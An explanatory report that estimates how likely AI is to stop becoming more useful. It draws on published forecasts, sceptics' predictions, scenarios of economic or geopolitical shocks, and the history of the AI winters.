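A complete halt lasting a year or more is very unlikely, though a single quarter without improvement would not be very surprising. Nearly all published forecasts are about a slowdown or a capability plateau, so at best they give an upper limit on the chance that AI stops becoming more useful. The main danger is a single large shock, such as a war or a financial crash, that cuts off several sources of improvement at once.

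### Published probabilities

The most relevant figure comes from the appliedAI Institute, which in August 2026 gave its Plateau projection a 5 percent chance over the next 36 months, against 50 percent for progress at the recent pace and 45 percent for faster progress. The institute treats these three projections as covering every possibility. A complete halt would be closest to Plateau, so its probability can be at most 5 percent. But Plateau also includes gains in reliability, speed and cost, so in most of those futures AI still becomes more useful. If one plateau in five brought no useful improvement, the chance of a complete halt would be 1 percent.

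The 5 percent is the institute's own judgement, and it may leave out some of the risk of a halt caused by a ban or a war. The institute distinguishes its projections only by the speed of technical progress and treats policy and public reaction as consequences of it.

In the Guardian interview that Landymore quotes, Yoshua Bengio called a stall unlikely and "a minority scenario", but gave no probability. By a wall, he meant an unforeseen difficulty that researchers don't solve quickly. That would be a capability plateau, which could end once they solved the problem. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which adopts the OECD's four scenarios and calls all of them plausible, including the stall. These views are compatible, because an event with a 5 percent chance, for example, is both plausible and unlikely.

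Hobbs and colleagues declined to give the OECD scenarios probabilities and wrote that the evidence was too weak to rule any of them out. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. Their view that AI might stay near its 2025 level carries less weight now, but the same uncertainty applies to a plateau that starts from today's higher level. Even in the OECD's stall scenario, products improve and are used more widely.

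The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked which description would fit best. Even in the slow scenario, AI becomes considerably more useful than it was in 2025. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. FRI counts an ability only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

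The average expert thinks that 28 percent of the panel will choose the slow scenario in 2030 and 23 percent the rapid one, according to technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first published these figures as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that they are predicted shares of a vote. For example, an expert who is certain that 28 percent of the panel will choose slow progress and 72 percent moderate would answer 28 percent for slow, while being sure that most of the panel will reject it. FRI has since corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

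The critic also complained that the panel could not choose stagnation. One of FRI's authors replied that the question was not meant to cover extremes, and that someone who expects even less progress can still choose the slow scenario as the best match. The author added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, so choosing it could mean they expected no further progress. Nobody can tell how much of the 28 percent reflects that view.

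Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used similar scenarios but asked for probabilities directly. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 percent chance, which leaves 38.6 percent for slow progress or anything slower. The median economist also expected American economic growth of 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, barely more than the 2.4 percent of the five years to 2025. Economists most often explained their growth forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, so the median forecast mainly concerns realised value and is not a prediction that AI will stall.

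Prediction markets add little evidence. Manifold's question about a great slowing of capability stood at 23 percent in September 2024, which is far too old to use as a forecast now. Another Manifold question, *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, stood at 21 percent in December 2025, but it had only nine traders and its rules seem to be backwards. The creator will resolve it to No if 2026 clearly brings no significant progress and to Yes otherwise, so traders who read only the title were betting on the opposite of what they intended.

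| Source | Figure | Event | Kind of stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI Institute | 5% | Plateau within 36 months of August 2026 | Capability plateau or severe slowdown |
| Bengio | "Unlikely", no number | Advances stall | Capability plateau |
| Hobbs and colleagues | None, but not ruled out | Progress stalls until 2030 | Capability plateau |
| FRI's panel | 28% of votes | Slow progress is the best match for 2030 | Mostly slowdown |
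| Karger and colleagues | 38.6% | Slow progress is the best match for 2030 | Mostly slowdown |

The figures are higher for the milder claims, as they should be. None of them is the probability of a complete halt.

### What the sceptics expect

Most sceptics predict that current methods will not lead to AGI. Someone can believe that, or think AGI is decades away, and still expect many years of useful improvement. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, FRI reports asking its panel separately about AGI timelines and near-term progress on METR's time horizon.

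Thane Ruthenis, one of the more pessimistic forecasters, predicted steep diminishing returns in *A Bear Case* and expected even GPT-6 to bring only subtle improvements. He thought reinforcement learning would produce tools that were reliable at some fixed tasks but failed outside them. But greater reliability at a fixed task raises p, the chance of an acceptable result, so AI would still become more useful. Ruthenis expects language models to be "very useful tools" by the 2030s, used throughout the economy. He also expects someone to find a better approach to AI, probably in that decade.

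Ruthenis's forecast has a mixed record so far. The uneven results on OpenAI's own tasks fit his view that AI improves task by task, but the surge in OpenAI's sales after GPT-6 suggests that customers found more than a subtle improvement. He made one exception in advance, writing that his other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics. The recent FrontierMath scores do not settle whether this exception applies, because he already expected AI to beat the benchmark by the end of 2025 and did not consider it especially hard.

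A commenter on his forecast comes closest to denying that AI is improving at all. The commenter calls everything since GPT-3.5 "window dressing" and says models have gained no fundamental ability since then, but accepts that they now solve harder mathematics and programming puzzles and does not call them useless. A firm that pays for programming would benefit from that improvement whether or not it was fundamental.

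Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that household robots would remain mostly demonstrations in 2026, and that people would look back on 2025 as the peak of the bubble. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 counts against the last prediction, though he allowed that valuations might rise further before they fell. None of these predictions rules out more useful AI, and he expected work on new approaches to grow. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he says a key claim of his 2022 essay was about "pure scaling", which makes it a claim about an input wall.

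Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that large language models are the way to build truly advanced AI. Landymore reports that he favours "world models", which learn from data about the physical world. Even if he is right about the limits of large language models, companies can keep making them cheaper and easier to use.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, another sceptical forecast, gives an example of improvement without greater intelligence. It predicts that the market for AI companions will at least double, partly because of more natural voices and better memory.

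So none of these sceptics predicts a complete halt. Their agreement is only modest evidence against one, because they were mostly arguing about AGI and nobody had asked them whether useful improvement might end.

### Shocks that could stop several kinds of progress at once

AI becomes more useful through better top models, cheaper small models, better chips, better tools and workflows, and specialised training. Suppose each of these five sources has a 20 percent chance of drying up over the next five years, and the failures are independent. The chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. A shock that stops all of them changes the calculation:

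P = q + (1 − q) · Πpᵢ

Here q is the chance of such a shock, and Πpᵢ is the chance that every source fails on its own. If q is 1 percent, P is 1.03 percent, so nearly all of the risk comes from the shock. Learning more about any one technical limit would therefore hardly change the total.

A slowdown may well have several causes at once. In Manifold's *If the progress of AI experiences a slowdown before 2030*, traders in December 2024 gave weaker algorithmic progress an 81 percent chance of being a cause, strict regulation 75 percent, hardware limits 59 percent, a shortage of data 57 percent and supply-chain disruption 45 percent. These add up to 317 percent, so the traders expected about three of the five causes together. However, the market was small, and its creator planned to settle unclear cases at 50 percent by default, which pulls prices towards that figure.

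An investment crash is probably the most likely of the large shocks. Landymore quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who argued that only AGI would justify the spending now planned. Some of the money circulates within the industry. Nvidia, for example, pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. If investors concluded that AGI was not coming, losses could spread quickly between companies. The technology analyst Benedict Evans is less worried. He notes that oil and gas companies spend about $600 billion a year and that AI can be a large business without AGI.

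A crash would mainly raise the price of running AI, which is a in the value identity. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it had to cover all of its costs from sales and kept its customers, its prices would roughly double. In the $50 task from the previous section, the user saves $10 when running the model costs $5. If the price doubles to $10, the saving falls to $5. If only chips then improve, halving the price every two years, the saving returns to $10 after two years and reaches $11.46 after three. The user would save less than before the crash for two years, but the gain over all three years would be about 15 percent, well above the 5 percent threshold for a complete halt.

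A complete halt is more likely on tasks that AI already does cheaply. If running the model costs 50 cents, the user saves $14.50. After the same crash and three years of better chips, the user would save $14.65, or 1 percent more. Usefulness on such tasks would stop growing unless someone raised the success rate or made checking easier. A crash would cut the budgets for that work, but users could still improve their own procedures.

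A crash could also make AI cheaper. Developers who cancelled large training runs would have spare chips, and bankrupt data centres might sell computing power below cost. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s left so much unused fibre-optic cable that internet capacity stayed cheap for years. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, American investment stalls, but smaller, cheaper models spread and run on local machines.

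A war or blockade around Taiwan would disrupt the supply of new chips, because the island's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Replacing those factories would take years, and customers would bid up the price of the remaining computing power. But existing chips would keep working. Epoch AI's figures on the world's capacity to run agents imply that the amount of work each unit of computing power can support recently grew about 1.8-fold in a year. If that improvement continued with no new chips, and a tenth of the old ones failed each year, capacity would still grow 1.6-fold a year. Such a war could easily prevent any gain for a year, but to prevent gains for longer it would also have to stop work on software.

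The effect of a legal ban depends on what it covers. A ban on training larger models would hold back p on the hardest tasks, but customers could still get cheaper models and better tools. A ban on use would prevent customers from choosing AI at all, so s and the saving would both fall to zero wherever the law was enforced. Italy came close to this in 2023, when an order from its data-protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there, but the service returned about four weeks later. A worldwide halt would require the main AI powers to restrict small models and ordinary use as well as frontier training. Few politicians are proposing that, though such a law could last longer than any of the other shocks.

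Security failures would mostly raise k, the cost of instructing AI and checking its work, but they would also raise the expected damage from errors that nobody catches. In the $50 task, an extra $10 of checking would eliminate the saving. Firms would probably withdraw agents that can move money or read customer records but keep using AI for drafts and translations. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes, passengers flew on other aircraft. AI customers might not have a safe alternative if the same attack worked on every leading model. Even then, companies could restore access one use at a time as they found defences.

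| Shock | Terms it worsens | Likely length | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment crash | a, and s if firms cut budgets | One to three years | Released models, spare chips, users' know-how |
| Loss of chip supply | a and s | Two to five years | Existing chips, better software |
| Ban on use | s and the saving itself | As long as the law lasts | Open-weight copies, use in other countries |
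| Security failure | k, s and damage from missed errors | Months to two years | Low-risk uses, users' know-how |

The lengths in the table are judgements. One shock could also cause others. A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips, sink the shares of AI companies and perhaps lead governments to reserve the remaining computing power for their armed forces. Of all the cases considered here, this is the most likely to stop useful improvement for more than a year.

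### Did useful AI stop improving during the AI winters?

AI has twice lost much of its funding, in periods now called AI winters. The first lasted roughly from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to 1993. Both followed years in which researchers promised far more than they delivered.

In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led to deep cuts in university AI research. The American defence research agency ended its main programme on speech recognition in 1976. That year Harpy, a system developed under the programme at Carnegie Mellon University, could recognise sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Another line of research produced expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. In a test published in 1979, Stanford's MYCIN recommended treatments for infections about as well as the university's medical experts, but hospitals never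 used it routinely.

Capability therefore grew during the first winter, but ordinary customers got very little from it. One could fairly call most of those years a complete halt in useful improvement, or say that there was too little useful AI for the term to apply. The main exception came at the very end, in 1980, when the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using an expert system called XCON to choose the parts for customers' orders. By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year.

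The second AI winter began when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, partly because cheaper general-purpose machines could now run the same programs. This change benefited users, though it helped ruin the manufacturers. Many firms also gave up expert systems because their rules were expensive to maintain. Others kept using them, and American Express introduced one in the late 1980s to help its staff approve unusual purchases.

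Speech recognition became a commercial product during the same period. In 1990 Dragon Systems began selling a dictation program that cost about $9,000 and required users to pause after each word. Two years later AT&T introduced a telephone system that recognized only a handful of phrases but soon handled more than a billion calls a year. By 1997 Dragon had a $695 program that could handle continuous speech.

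In 1989 LeCun, then at Bell Labs, trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. Banks began using a successor in the mid-1990s, and by the end of the decade it was reading more than a tenth of American cheques. The research had continued through the AI winter, but users benefited only after it ended.

The second AI winter, unlike the first, is good evidence that useful AI can improve while funding falls. In the 1980s, demand for personal computers kept chips improving regardless of what happened to AI, but AI companies now buy so many advanced chips that a crash in AI could slow progress in chips too. However, more than a billion people now use AI every week and anyone can download capable models, so many more people would have a reason to keep improving them.

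### A quarter, a year and five years

A threshold of 5 percent over three years is equivalent to about 0.4 percent over a quarter, 1.6 percent over a year and 8.5 percent over five years. Any estimate of how likely AI is to fall short of these thresholds is a judgement.

The chance of a complete halt lasting a single quarter is perhaps one in ten. A delayed release and a price increase by a popular provider could be enough to cause one. List prices in Zhu's index did not fall in the first half of 2026, which shows that one source of improvement can pause for months. A flat quarter would be very weak evidence about the future of AI, and nobody currently measures usefulness precisely enough to detect one.

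A reasonable estimate of the chance of a complete halt lasting a full year is about 2 percent. Developers usually have better models in testing, and cheaper versions of existing models tend to follow within months. So only a severe shock early in the year would probably cancel out all of those gains.

A five-year halt is even less likely, at around 1 percent. A longer period leaves more time for a severe shock, but also more time to recover from one. If the chance of a severe shock is 2 percent each year, the chance of at least one over five years is about 10 percent. Most such shocks would not cause a five-year halt. A shock in the fourth year would have to undo three years of gains, and one in the first year would have to last until nearly the end. If one severe shock in ten did enough damage, the chance of a halt would be about 1 percent. The risk would be higher for a five-year period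 that began after the best models had plateaued and most of the savings from cheaper models had already arrived.

The record is too short to confirm any of these numbers. Even if half of all years brought a halt, four good years in a row, like those since ChatGPT came out, would happen about 6 percent of the time, so the record alone cannot show that the true rate is as low as 2 percent. The case for "very unlikely" rests instead on the number of separate ways to make AI more useful, and on a guess about how often wars, crashes and bans would block all of them. Someone who puts the chance of a severe shock at 10 percent a year would get about 4 percent for a five-year halt. They could still call that unlikely, but they would have good reason not to call a one-year halt "very unlikely".
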